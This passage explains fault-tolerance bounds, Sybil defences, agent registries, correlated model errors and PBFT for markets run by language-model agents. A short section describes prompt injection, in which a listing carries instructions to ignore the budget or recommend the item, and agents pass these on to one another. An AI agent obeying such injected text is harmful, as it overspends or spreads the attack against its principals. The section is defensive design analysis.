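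A market that adds a record-keeper may have to raise its quorum. If a market with four record-keepers adds a fifth and still acts on three votes, the groups {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5} share only record-keeper 3, which may be the faulty one. The quorum must be larger than (n + f) / 2, so five record-keepers need four votes.

### When an honest majority is enough

These bounds require more than an honest majority, though people often take them to mean only that. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026), for example, explains the condition n ≥ 3f + 1 by saying that it lets the honest agents form a strict majority, which is true but is a weaker condition. Suppose that three of seven record-keepers are faulty. Two of the four honest ones hear from A first and vote for A, and the other two vote for B. The three faulty ones vote for A in messages to one pair and for B in messages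 to the other. Each buyer now has five votes, a full quorum.

Lowering the quorum to a simple majority of four makes things worse, because it then takes only two faulty record-keepers to do the same damage. If the five honest ones split three to two and the two faulty ones vote for both sides, A gets five votes and B gets four, so both reach the quorum.

A majority is enough when record-keepers can only crash, because any two majorities share at least one member, and that member never votes for both buyers. If a market's operators are confident that crashes are the only faults, they can use 2f + 1 record-keepers and a quorum of f + 1. With this design, however, a single record-keeper that lies can cause a double sale.

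All of these bounds describe the worst case. Anand and Pappas gave language-model agents a filter that discards extreme numbers, and the agents kept agreeing even when more than a third of the group was hostile. The hostile agents chose numbers near the ends of the range, which the filter removed, and Anand and Pappas note that a subtler attacker could have evaded it. Staying within the bound does not guarantee success either, because the bound means only that some protocol works. Without the filter, the same agents often failed to reach agreement even when far fewer of them were hostile.

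### What signatures change

The proof for three record-keepers depends on record-keeper 3 being able to misreport what record-keeper 1 said. A digital signature prevents this, because record-keeper 3 would have to produce record-keeper 1's signature on the name B. If record-keeper 1 signed both names, the other two exchange the signed messages, see that it equivocated, and both enter "no sale". Three record-keepers can therefore survive one Byzantine fault if nobody can forge an honest record-keeper's signature and the network is synchronous.

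Under those conditions, the Dolev-Strong protocol survives any number of faults as long as at least two record-keepers are honest (n ≥ f + 2). A group of seven can survive five faulty members, compared with two when messages are unsigned. The protocol takes f + 1 rounds, and the extra rounds guard against a trick that a faulty sender can play at the last moment.

Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a blog on distributed computing, illustrates the trick with a simpler two-round protocol. Record-keepers forward every signed name they receive. At the end, a record-keeper that has seen exactly one name enters it; otherwise it enters "no sale". A faulty record-keeper 1 sends nothing in the first round and a signed "A" to record-keeper 2 alone in the second. Record-keeper 2 enters A but has no time left to forward it, so record-keeper 3 enters "no sale".

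The remedy is to require more signatures on later messages. In round k, a name counts only if k different record-keepers have signed it, starting with the original sender. Record-keeper 2 now rejects the late "A" because it has one signature and needs two. In the final round, a name needs f + 1 signatures. At least one of them is from an honest record-keeper, which sent the name to everyone when it signed. No honest record-keeper can therefore be the only one to learn of it.

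Dolev and Strong also proved that no protocol can guarantee agreement in f rounds or fewer, whatever information the messages contain. This holds even if the only thing faulty participants do wrong is fail to pass messages on.

The agreement can survive fewer faulty record-keepers if traders who read the record later must also be able to rely on it. According to Decentralized Thoughts, the protocol fails for passive or offline clients if at least half of the record-keepers are faulty. A buyer's agent that connects an hour after the sale may find signed messages for A and for B. It can't tell which of them arrived in time to count, because a signature doesn't show when a message arrived. The agent can rely on the majority's report only if most record-keepers are honest, which requires n ≥ 2f + 1.

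With n = 2f + 1, randomised protocols can also save time. *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds* presents protocols that finish in an average of 10 rounds if the attacker must choose in advance which machines to corrupt, and 16 if a powerful attacker can choose during the run. Neither figure grows with f, whereas the Dolev–Strong protocol needs 51 rounds to survive 50 faults. An honest majority is therefore enough against Byzantine faults too, if messages carry signatures and arrive on time.

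### Why late messages bring back 3f + 1

The Dolev–Strong protocol depends on messages arriving on time. If an honest record-keeper's message takes three seconds on a network with a supposed limit of two seconds, one recipient may accept a name that another rejects as late. Designers can set a generous limit, but then every round takes longer. Treating late machines as faulty doesn't solve the problem, because if the limit is too short, all the record-keepers could soon count as faulty, and the protocol guarantees nothing about faulty machines.

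Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, proved in 1988 that under partial synchrony the bound is 3f + 1 with or without signatures. Suppose that three record-keepers sign everything, one of them may be faulty, and each starts with the buyer it heard from first. Compare three situations:

- **Record-keeper 3 is down.** Record-keepers 1 and 2 both heard from A. They can't wait forever for a machine that may never return, so at some point they enter A. Entering B would be wrong, because record-keeper 3 might only be slow and might also have heard from A.
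- **Record-keeper 1 is down.** Record-keepers 2 and 3 both heard from B, and for the same reasons they eventually enter B.
- **Record-keeper 2 is faulty.** Record-keeper 1 heard from A, record-keeper 3 heard from B, and messages between those two are slow. Record-keeper 2 deals with record-keeper 1 as if it had heard from A, and with record-keeper 3 as if it had heard from B. Record-keeper 1 sees what it would see if record-keeper 3 were down, so it enters A. Record-keeper 3 sees what it would see if record-keeper 1 were down, so it enters B.

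Record-keeper 2 signed both of its contradictory statements with its own key, so it forged nothing. Together, the statements prove that it equivocated, but the honest record-keepers can compare them only after they have decided. Replacing each record-keeper with a group of up to f extends the argument to every n up to 3f. A similar argument with two groups, each of which assumes the other has crashed, shows that tolerating crash faults alone requires n ≥ 2f + 1 under partial synchrony.

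The extra machines make the market's safety independent of timing. In the protocols of Dwork and colleagues, a record-keeper that votes for a name locks onto it, and a decision needs 2f + 1 such votes. At least f + 1 of those voters are honest and stay locked in later attempts, which leaves at most 2f record-keepers to vote for another name, one fewer than a decision needs. If the network never stabilizes, the market may stop deciding, but it won't sell the camera twice. Once the network stabilizes, the version with signatures decides within 4(n + 1) rounds, or 20 rounds for four record-keepers.

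### No guaranteed decision without a time limit

Partial synchrony still assumes that messages start arriving on time at some point. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) showed that without this assumption, on an asynchronous network, no deterministic protocol (one without random choices) can guarantee a decision if even one participant may crash. Participants cannot tell a crashed machine from a slow one, so the result holds even if none of them lies and the network delivers every message correctly and exactly once.

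For the proof, call the state of a sale open if either buyer could still get the camera, and settled if only one can.

At least one starting state is open. A sequence of starting states can run from "every record-keeper prefers A" to "every record-keeper prefers B", changing one preference at a time. Validity settles the first state on A and the last on B. If every state in the sequence were settled, a state settled on A would be next to one settled on B, and the two would differ only in one record-keeper's preference. But if that record-keeper crashes before it sends anything, the others behave identically in both states and enter the same name, so the two states can't be settled on different buyers.

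The network can also keep an open sale open while delivering any waiting message m. Suppose it couldn't, so that delivering m always settled the sale. Then there would be two open states, separated by a single step s, such that delivering m settles the first on A and the second on B.

- If s and m involve different record-keepers, their order makes no difference. Delivering m and then taking step s leads to the same state as taking step s and then delivering m. That state would be settled on both A and B, which is impossible.
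- If s and m involve the same record-keeper, let it pause. The others have to decide without it, because it may have crashed. When it resumes, it can still receive m immediately, which leads to A, or take step s first, which leads to B. But the others have already decided, so one of these outcomes contradicts their decision.

The network can therefore deliver every message in turn and still keep the sale open forever. This can happen even if no record-keeper crashes, because the others cannot wait for a slow one that might have crashed.

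Harvard's *Fischer-Lynch-Paterson impossibility*, a set of lecture notes, explains that an algorithm in this setting may cope with many single failures, but none can cope with every possible one. Fischer and colleagues wrote that their result doesn't mean such problems can't be solved in practice. They also showed that a protocol can always reach a decision if a majority of participants are working at the start and nobody crashes after that, so the difficulty comes from crashes during the protocol. Gafni and Losa (2023), in *Time Is Not a Healer, but It Sure Makes Hindsight 20:20*, discuss the theorem alongside a later result by Loui and Abu-Amara, who proved the same impossibility for programs that communicate through shared memory.

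Timing assumptions are one way around the theorem. Dolev, Dwork and Stockmeyer showed in *On the Minimal Synchronism Needed for Distributed Consensus* that deterministic protocols need a limit on message delays and a limit on how much faster one machine may run than another. If either limit is missing altogether, a single crash can again prevent a decision.

The other way is to use randomness. In a simple version, record-keepers whose votes are split toss coins to choose their next vote. Three honest record-keepers have a one-in-four chance of all getting the same result in each round, so the chance of 20 rounds without a match is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. A run can still last any length of time, but the probability of never deciding is zero. With dozens of record-keepers, separate coins would almost never all match, so larger systems use a shared coin that nobody can predict. Asynchronous protocols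 that use randomness still need n ≥ 3f + 1 to tolerate f Byzantine faults.

### When some record-keepers can't talk directly

The proofs so far assume that every record-keeper can send messages directly to every other. Suppose record-keepers 1 and 4 can communicate only through 2 and 3. Record-keeper 2 tells record-keeper 4 that record-keeper 1 named A, but record-keeper 3 says that record-keeper 1 named B. One of the two messengers is faulty, and record-keeper 4 can't tell which, even though the market has the four record-keepers needed to tolerate one fault.

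A network's connectivity is the smallest number of participants whose removal would cut it into separate parts. Without signatures, agreement requires a connectivity of at least 2f + 1 as well as n ≥ 3f + 1. Any two record-keepers without a direct link then have at least 2f + 1 routes between them that share no intermediate participant. Faulty participants can corrupt at most f of these routes, so the true message arrives on at least f + 1, which is a majority. With a connectivity of only 2f, faulty participants may control half the routes, and the recipient may receive equal numbers of true and false messages.

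Four record-keepers that must survive one fault need a connectivity of three, which means a direct link between every pair. Seven record-keepers that must survive two faults need a connectivity of five, so each must have direct links to at least five of the other six. A ring of any size has a connectivity of two and can't survive even one Byzantine fault without signatures.

Signatures make sparse networks easier to use, because a relay can drop or delay a signed message but can't alter it undetected. On a synchronous network, Lamport and colleagues' protocol requires only that the honest participants remain connected to one another, which a connectivity of f + 1 guarantees. It takes f + d rounds, where d is the largest number of links that a message between two honest participants has to cross.

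### Choosing a bound

The row for partial synchrony and Byzantine faults is usually the right starting point for a market whose record-keepers communicate over the internet and may be dishonest. A designer can use fewer machines, as other rows allow, only if they can defend a stronger assumption. Rules for fair ordering can raise the required number further, as in the Aequitas bounds. The table assumes that every record-keeper can reach every other directly, except in the last row.

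| Assumption | Bound | Rounds | What fails if the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known time limit, crash faults only | n ≥ f + 1 | f + 1 | A late message or a lying machine can leave honest record-keepers with different buyers |
| Known time limit, Byzantine faults, no signatures | n ≥ 3f + 1 | f + 1 | Late messages can split the record |
| Known time limit, Byzantine faults, signatures, nobody relies on the record from outside | n ≥ f + 2 | f + 1 | Late messages or stolen keys can split the record, and traders who read it later may not know which version to believe |
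| The same, but traders read the record later | n ≥ 2f + 1 | f + 1, or about 10 to 16 on average with randomness | Late messages or stolen keys can split the record |
| Partial synchrony, crash faults only | n ≥ 2f + 1 | No maximum until the network settles, then a number that grows with f | A single lying machine can cause a double sale; if the network never settles, sales may stop |
| Partial synchrony, Byzantine faults, with or without signatures | n ≥ 3f + 1 | No maximum until the network settles, then a number that grows with f | If the network never settles, sales may stop but the record stays consistent; with more than f faults, a double sale is possible |
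| No time limit, no random choices | None works if even one participant may crash | No guaranteed end | If messages are in fact punctual, the designer has ruled out protocols that would work |
| No time limit, random choices, Byzantine faults | n ≥ 3f + 1 | No maximum, but a small average with a shared coin | If an attacker can predict the coin, it may be able to delay a decision indefinitely |
| Known time limit, Byzantine faults, no signatures, some direct links missing | n ≥ 3f + 1 and connectivity ≥ 2f + 1 | More than with direct links, because relaying takes time | If real connectivity is lower, faulty relays can make honest record-keepers disagree |

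## Keeping faulty participants below the limit

A market with seven record-keepers can survive two Byzantine faults, and one with thirteen can survive four. Suppose each record-keeper independently has a 5% chance of being faulty on any given day. The chance that exactly k of the n record-keepers are faulty is then C(n, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k record-keepers out of n. Summing over three or more faults among seven gives 0.38%, or about one day in 270. Summing over five or more among thirteen gives 0.03%, or about one day in 3,500.

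These figures depend on faults being independent. Faults can be linked if one party holds several of the places under different names, or if several honest record-keepers share a program, a model or a data source and go wrong together. In either case, the number of faulty participants can exceed the market's limit far more often than the formula predicts.

### One party with many names

If one firm secretly runs three of the seven record-keepers and has a 5% chance of being dishonest, there is at least a 5% chance of three faults, more than ten times the figure for independent machines. Multiple identities secretly run by one party are called Sybil identities, after a 1973 book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities.

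John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) examines how strangers on a network could show that two names belong to two different parties. If no authority vouches for them, the only direct evidence is a task that one party could not do alone. A record-keeper might send each applicant a random number and ask for text to put around it so that the hash of the whole string ends in, say, twenty binary zeros. A hash function scrambles any input into an unpredictable number, so finding such text takes about a million attempts, while checking it takes one.

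The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest applicant, so someone with ten times that applicant's computing power can solve ten puzzles and claim ten names. Testing applicants at different times is worse, because one machine can reuse its processor to pass the test any number of times under different names. Storage is harder to reuse, because the record-keeper can give each applicant a large file of random data and keep asking for excerpts. But honest applicants then have to fill most of their disks with that data.

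Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem either. If four vouchers are enough, four colluding members can admit an unlimited number of false names. False names can get in even without collusion if members each choose when to test applicants. With twelve honest members, one ordinary machine can get four vouchers for each of three names by passing the first four members' tests under one name, the next four under a second and the last four under a third.

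Douceur concluded that such tests work only if all parties have nearly identical resources, everyone tests all the names at the same moment, and a new name needs more vouchers than there are faulty parties. He considered these conditions unrealistic in a large network, even though his model favored the defenders and assumed that every message arrives on time. If each dishonest party can hold g names, the share of faulty parties a system can tolerate is the share of faulty names it can tolerate divided by g. For example, a market that can survive faults in 30% of its names can survive dishonesty in only 3% of its participants if each dishonest participant holds ten names.

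### Permission, work or a deposit

One answer is to appoint an authority that decides who may join. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* calls trusted certification the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely, but notes that Douceur offered no way to ensure that each party gets only one certificate. In practice, someone has to check applicants by hand or in person, and must also find and revoke lost or stolen identities. That is manageable for a market with seven record-keepers, where the operator can check whether any of the seven companies have the same owner, but it would be slow and expensive for thousands.

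Some systems implicitly depend on an authority. A market that admits one participant per phone number relies on the phone companies to make numbers hard to collect. Douceur warned that unrelated changes can undermine such arrangements. His example was a proposed privacy feature for internet addresses, which would have weakened systems that used those addresses to tell machines apart.

The alternative is to base each participant's influence on a scarce resource instead of counting names. In Bitcoin, a participant's chance of adding the next block is proportional to the computing work it does, so dividing a warehouse of machines among a hundred names gains nothing. Ethereum weighs its record-keepers' votes by the money they have deposited. The fault limit then applies to shares of the total deposits, so the record stays consistent as long as faulty parties hold less than a third, however many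 names they use. A rich attacker can still buy that third, so the deposits have to be large enough to make the attack unprofitable.

Counting money can also hide a concentration of control. If a company votes on behalf of thousands of depositors, a single error or instruction there affects all their votes.

### Why a fresh name defeats a reputation

These defences protect the vote on the record, but traders can use false names too. Traders often judge each other by reputation, which is tied to a name. If new sellers start with a score of 0.8, a seller whose score has fallen to 0.4 through cheating can get back to 0.8 by taking a new name.

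In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) tested language-model agents in a market of this kind, which they call the Lemon Market. Twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers over 50 steps. Sellers knew the condition of each car, but buyers saw at most five listings at a time, each with only a description, a price and the seller's reputation. One fraudulent party ran three, six or nine of the twelve seller identities. It sold only poor cars, described them as better than they were, and wrote in a different style under each name. A poor car was worth $5,000 and a mint one sold for at least $42,500, so a buyer who paid for a mint car and got a poor one lost at least $37,500.

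After a purchase, the buyer could vote the seller up or down. A seller's reputation was the share of its last ten votes that were positive. When a fraudulent identity's reputation fell below 0.3, the fraudster retired that identity and opened a new one with a reputation of 0.8.

The fraudster took less than 5% of revenue with three fraudulent identities and, with nine, between 10% and 17%, depending on which model the buyers used (Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT 5.4). That is far less than its 75% share of the seller identities, so the buyers avoided most of the bad listings. But they also traded less, and bids fell from about 10 per step with three fraudulent identities to 6 with nine. Karten and colleagues attribute the fall to buyers passing on suspicious listings. Part of it may also be because only three honest sellers were left, which gave buyers fewer good cars to choose from.

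The reputation scores contained useful information despite the resets. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect scores while the fraudulent identities dropped to between 0.4 and 0.5, but the buyers didn't use this difference systematically. When Karten and colleagues instructed Gemini buyers to compare each car's price, description and seller reputation, the fraudster's revenue share fell by roughly 30% in the market with six fraudulent identities.

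The experiment does not show how much of the damage came from the resets, because Karten and colleagues ran no version in which the fraudster had to keep its old names. They also ran each setting only three times, and their fraudster waited longer than it needed to before switching names. Since a new name started with a score of 0.8, a real fraudster would gain by switching as soon as its score dropped below that, and buyers would then have much less warning.

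A market can remove the benefit of switching names by starting every new seller with the lowest reputation. Honest newcomers must then accept poor terms until they build a record, which protects established sellers from competition. The market can also charge for each new name, or attach reputations to companies with verified identities.

### ERC-8004, a public register of agents

ERC-8004 is an Ethereum standard for registering agents, in use since January 2026. Anyone can create an identity, which is a blockchain token linked to a file that describes the agent and how to reach it. A second register holds ratings of the agents, and the standard also provides for a third to hold independent checks of their work.

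The registration proves that the file belongs to the token, but according to Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, it can't guarantee that the advertised capabilities work or that the agent is not malicious. The owner can also transfer the token, so the current owner may not be the one who earned the agent's good ratings.

That version of the standard required an agent to authorise each reviewer in advance, and its text included the caveat that fake identities could still inflate a reputation. The rule would have kept rivals from posting bad reviews of an agent they had never dealt with, but it would also have let an agent refuse to authorise a dissatisfied customer. The contracts now in use accept ratings from any address except those of the agent's registered owner and operators, and an owner can get around that exception by opening another wallet.

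In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found about 173,000 registered agents, but only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had both a valid file and at least one declared service. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a second study, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, that also found many registrations and little activity.

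Changing an agent's score is very cheap. To raise the average of n ratings from m to t, a cheat has to add n(t − m) / (100 − t) perfect ratings of 100. An agent with ten ratings that average 80 needs ten more to reach 90. Most agents have so few ratings that the median agent needs only one more, which costs 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. Lowering a score is even easier because the contracts put almost no limit on the size of a rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

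A median would resist a single extreme rating, but it becomes unreliable once most ratings are fake, and many may be fake. Xiong and colleagues traced the first payment into each reviewer's wallet and flagged groups of reviewers whose money came from the same source. They flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Removing those reviewers' ratings would have left 15.8%, 77.9% and 86.8% of rated agents, respectively, with no ratings. The method can wrongly flag strangers who received money from the same exchange's wallet, and it can miss a cheat who funds each wallet separately.

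Between 98.7% and 100% of ratings came with no evidence of a payment or a task. Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring each rating to refer to a real transaction. This would make fake ratings more expensive, but probably not by much on its own, because a seller can buy from itself and lose only the fees. They therefore also propose that the cost of influencing a score should rise with the amount of money that depends on it, and that ratings from any one source of funds have limited weight.

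The sums at risk are still small. The median agent on Base had received 70 cents in payments that the study could attribute to it. Xiong and colleagues did not establish whether the manipulation had cost anyone money.

### Card networks and registered agents

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay require developers to register their agents with the card network, which publishes each agent's public key in a directory. The agent signs its requests to a shop with the matching private key. In *Securing agentic commerce*, Lohe and Allen of Cloudflare explain how the company checks these requests on a shop's behalf. Cloudflare fetches the key and verifies the signature, which covers the shop's address and the page requested. It also confirms that the request has not expired, that its one-time code has not been used before, and that a label states whether the agent is browsing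 or paying.

A thief who copies the request can't reuse it, and an unregistered bot can't produce a valid signature. The signature shows only that the request came from someone with a registered key, though Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* says the process ensures that the request comes from a trustworthy source. A registered agent's signature remains valid even if the agent has a bug or someone has deceived it.

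Mastercard's Verifiable Intent is a separate scheme that creates a tamper-resistant record of the customer's authorisation and instructions, and of the agent's dealings with the shop. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) presents it as a joint project with Google. If the customer authorised $200 and the agent spent $300, the record should show who is right. It helps less if the agent stays within the budget but chooses the product that pays its provider the highest commission, which was one of the six banks' worries.

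Google and Mastercard have contributed designs to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards. According to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026), its working groups aim to let a service confirm that an agent acts for a particular user within set limits. In September 2026, Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International announced a common Know-Your-Agent framework. Biometric Update's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* reports that the framework is meant to link each agent to a validated operator, cardholder or organisation.

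| Scheme | What a successful check establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ERC-8004 registration | The description belongs to this token | Whether the agent works, who is behind it and how many other names that party has |
| Trusted Agent Protocol, Agent Pay | A registered key signed this request recently, and nobody has altered it | Whether the agent is working properly and doing what its principal asked |
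| Verifiable Intent | What the customer authorised | Whether the agent chose well within those limits |
| Know-Your-Agent (announced) | A validated party stands behind the agent | Whether that party is honest, and how many agents it runs |

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* argues that an agent's identity should bind together its operator, its service address, its model or software version, its authority over a wallet, its permitted tasks and evidence of its past behaviour. No scheme in the table establishes all of these. The operator matters most for limiting Sybil identities. If a market gives one vote to each registered key, one company can collect several votes by registering several keys, so the market should instead give one vote to each verified company.

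Little is known yet about how well the card schemes work in practice. Mastercard's chief executive said agent commerce was in its "early days", according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*. On 18 November 2026 Visa opened a programme for shops and payment companies to test how they recognise and authenticate agents' transactions. It started with more than 140 participants, as Business News This Week's *Visa Advances Global Agentic Commerce* reports.

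### Different models that make the same mistakes

Suppose the market has solved the identity problem, and seven unrelated companies each run one record-keeper. Each record-keeper uses a language model to judge whether a seller delivered what it promised, and a verdict needs five votes. No wrong verdict can pass if three models err in three different ways, but one will pass if five models make the same mistake. Using models from different companies as a precaution may provide less independence than it appears to.

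*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choices among them would have matched a third of the time. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which had more options, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

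Models from the same company, or built on the same architecture, agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. In work published at about the same time, Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

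Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. People who had studied from the same textbook would probably also agree on more than a third of their errors. For a market, though, it hardly matters whether the models agree because of shared training or because the question is misleading, since the wrong verdict gets the votes either way.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a language model. If 20 firms chose independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm picked a model at random, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, so the gap may not all be due to error, but it shows that decisions made by separate firms can be far from independent.

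Having one model check another's work has the same problem. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models, the marking model overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. The effect was strongest for models from the same company. A checker is more useful if it relies on something other than a model's judgement, such as a receipt, a signature or a simple price limit.

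### Hostile text that passes between agents

Language-model agents also share a weakness that an attacker can exploit. They receive their instructions as text, the same form in which they read listings, reviews and messages from other agents. An attacker can therefore put an instruction in a listing, such as to ignore the budget or recommend the item to others. An agent that mistakes this for a legitimate instruction may follow it. If the agent then repeats the instruction in its own messages, the next agent receives it from a source it has reason to trust.

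One hostile listing can turn many honest agents faulty at once, especially if they run on the same model and respond to the text in the same way. Signatures don't stop this, because a deceived agent signs its messages with its own valid key. A market can limit the damage by passing structured data between agents, such as a price, a quantity and an item number, instead of free text. It can also have a fixed program enforce spending limits, which text in a listing can't override.

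### When Ethereum stopped finalising blocks

Record-keepers that use no language models can also fail from shared causes. Ethereum treats a block as final, and therefore irreversible, once record-keepers with two thirds of the deposited money have voted for it. Thousands of people and companies take part, but most run one of a few programs, called clients.

Ethereum stopped finalising blocks for three epochs (about 19 minutes) on 11 May 2023 and for eight epochs (about 51 minutes) the next day, according to EthStaker's *Finality issue May 2023* (2023). Thiery (2023), in *Cascading Network Effects on Ethereum's Finality*, traced the problem to how some clients, including Prysm and Teku, handled valid but old votes. To check such a vote, a client had to reconstruct an earlier state of the record. EtherWorld explains that machines did this repeatedly until they ran short of processing power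 and memory and could not keep up with the chain. Participation in one epoch fell to about 30%, according to Blockworks' *Ethereum Devs Issue Final Report on Finality SNAFU*.

The failure did not require any of the affected record-keepers to be dishonest, and their owners were connected only by the software they had installed. Users could still make transactions, but for those minutes they had no guarantee that the transactions were irreversible. The second interruption also activated an emergency rule for the first time on the main network. Under this rule, after more than four epochs without finality, Ethereum gradually reduces the deposits of absent record-keepers until those still voting hold two thirds of the total again.

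The network recovered before that was necessary. In a statement quoted in The Block's *Ethereum developers release patches for recent beacon chain finality issues*, the Ethereum Foundation credited the variety of clients for the recovery, because some did not have the fault and kept working while the rest caught up. Both teams then released corrected versions.

In February 2025, three widely used clients had the same kind of wrong setting for Holesky, an Ethereum test network, and most of its record-keepers voted for an invalid block. The network took about two weeks to finalise blocks again. In December 2025, another fault in Prysm removed about a quarter of the votes on the main network, which still had more than the two thirds it needs. Holesky's kind of failure is more dangerous because the protocol can finalise a wrong block if two thirds of the record-keepers vote for it, whereas missing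 votes only delay a decision.

### What one shared cause does to the odds

The calculation for independent faults needs a small change to include a shared cause. Suppose there is a 2% chance each day that one event, such as a bad software update, disables every record-keeper. For seven record-keepers, the chance of exceeding the limit becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0038, or about 2.4%.

| Record-keepers | Faults survived | Chance of exceeding the limit, independent faults only | With a 2% chance that one cause disables all |
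|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.4% | 3.4% |
| 7 | 2 | 0.38% | 2.4% |
| 13 | 4 | 0.03% | 2.0% |
| 31 | 10 | less than 0.0001% | 2.0% |

Going from seven record-keepers to thirteen cuts the risk from independent faults to less than a tenth of its previous level, but the total risk falls only from 2.4% to 2.0%. Adding more record-keepers cannot bring it below 2%. Once a market has about seven, its designer will usually reduce the risk more by making the shared cause less likely, or by limiting how many machines it can reach, than by adding record-keepers.

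To survive the failure of any one program, a market must have no more than f record-keepers running the same program. Three programs can then cover at most 3f of the 3f + 1 record-keepers, so a market of any size needs at least four programs. The same minimum applies to cloud providers, language models, data sources and owners. Similarly, if no more than f machines install a new version of a program at first, a fault in that version can't by itself push the number of faulty machines above f.

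Four programs are the minimum and leave little room for other faults. Suppose thirteen record-keepers run four programs, in groups of four, three, three and three, and each program independently has a 2% chance of failing. The total risk of exceeding the limit is then about 1.4%, only slightly better than 2.0%. If the program with four users fails, the system reaches its limit of four faults, and there is a 37% chance that at least one of the other nine machines is independently faulty. With 31 record-keepers spread as evenly as possible over six programs, the risk falls to about 0.5%, so adding machines helps again once they don't all depend on the same program.

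These last figures assume that the programs fail independently. Holesky's three clients did not, and the models that Kim and colleagues compared often made the same mistakes. A designer who can't show that two programs or models are independent should count them as one.

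## Running an agreement protocol, step by step

Four record-keepers can tolerate one Byzantine fault, but only if they exchange the right messages in the right order. Many protocols in use today descend from PBFT, which Castro and Liskov designed at MIT and described in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (1999). Two earlier systems, Rampart and SecureRing, expelled record-keepers that seemed too slow. An attacker who controlled one record-keeper could delay honest ones until the group expelled them, leaving too few to tolerate the faulty one. PBFT never needs to expel record-keepers, and it relies on timing only for liveness.

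### The five steps of a sale

One record-keeper, the leader (or "primary"), gives each request a number, and all the record-keepers carry out requests in numerical order. Suppose record-keeper 1 leads, the next free number is 57, and record-keeper 4 is faulty and sends nothing. A's agent accepts the offer of the camera.

1. **Request.** A's agent signs its acceptance and sends it to the leader.
2. **Pre-prepare.** The leader assigns it number 57 and sends a signed proposal to the other record-keepers. This proves only that the leader made the proposal, since it may have sent a different one to someone else. A record-keeper accepts the proposal if the signatures are valid and it has not accepted another request as number 57 from this leader.
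3. **Prepare.** Each record-keeper that accepts the proposal sends a signed vote for it to all the others. The leader's proposal counts as its own vote. Three matching votes prove that no other request can become number 57 under this leader, because any two groups of three share an honest member, which votes only once.
4. **Commit.** A record-keeper that holds three matching prepare votes sends everyone a commit vote. Three matching commit votes prove that at least two honest record-keepers hold the evidence from the prepare step. The record-keeper now enters the sale, once it has carried out every request with a lower number.
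5. **Reply.** Each record-keeper sends the result directly to A's agent, which waits for two matching replies. At most one sender can be lying, so at least one of the two is honest.

If B's acceptance then gets number 58, every honest record-keeper refuses it. Castro and Liskov note, however, that a faulty client can write garbage wherever it has write permission.

When all four record-keepers work, the leader sends three proposals, the other three send three prepare votes each, and all four send three commit votes each. That makes 24 messages, not counting those to and from the buyer. For n record-keepers the total is 2n(n − 1), so 100 record-keepers would send 19,800 messages. The buyer waits for five messages in sequence, one per step. The record-keepers can reduce this to four by carrying out a request before the commit votes arrive, but the buyer must then wait for three matching replies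 instead of two.

An empty request took 3.35 milliseconds on four workstations linked by a local network, compared with 0.82 on a single server. Castro and Liskov also built a replicated file server, which took 3% longer than a standard commercial one to finish a software-development workload. This comparison slightly favors PBFT, because the commercial server had to write some changes to disk before answering, while the replicated one relied on its extra copies. The replicated server took 26% longer than an otherwise identical server without replication.

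### Why there are two rounds of votes

Suppose the record-keepers skipped the commit step and entered a sale as soon as they held three matching prepare votes. Record-keeper 1 is now the faulty one. Record-keeper 2 receives votes for A from record-keepers 1 and 3, adds its own and enters A. Its connection fails before its vote reaches another honest record-keeper. Record-keepers 1, 3 and 4 move on to a new leader. Record-keeper 3 has only two votes for A, record-keeper 4 has at most two, and record-keeper 1 hides its votes. The new leader sees no evidence that anyone sold the camera and gives number 57 to B, so the camera has two owners when record-keeper 2 reconnects.

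The commit step closes this gap. Record-keeper 2 waits until three record-keepers, including itself, have declared that they hold three votes for A. At most one of those declarations is false, so at least two honest record-keepers hold those votes. Any three record-keepers that choose a new leader must include at least one of these two.

### A leader that names two buyers

Record-keeper 1 is again the faulty leader, and the other three are honest. It proposes A's purchase as number 57 to record-keepers 2 and 3, and B's purchase as number 57 to record-keeper 4.

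Record-keepers 2 and 3 vote for A, which has three votes with the leader's. Record-keeper 4 votes for B, which has only two. Nobody can supply a third vote for B, because record-keepers 2 and 3 have already voted on number 57. The lie has therefore failed, but the leader can still interfere with the commit step, where A needs three votes and record-keepers 2 and 3 can supply only two:

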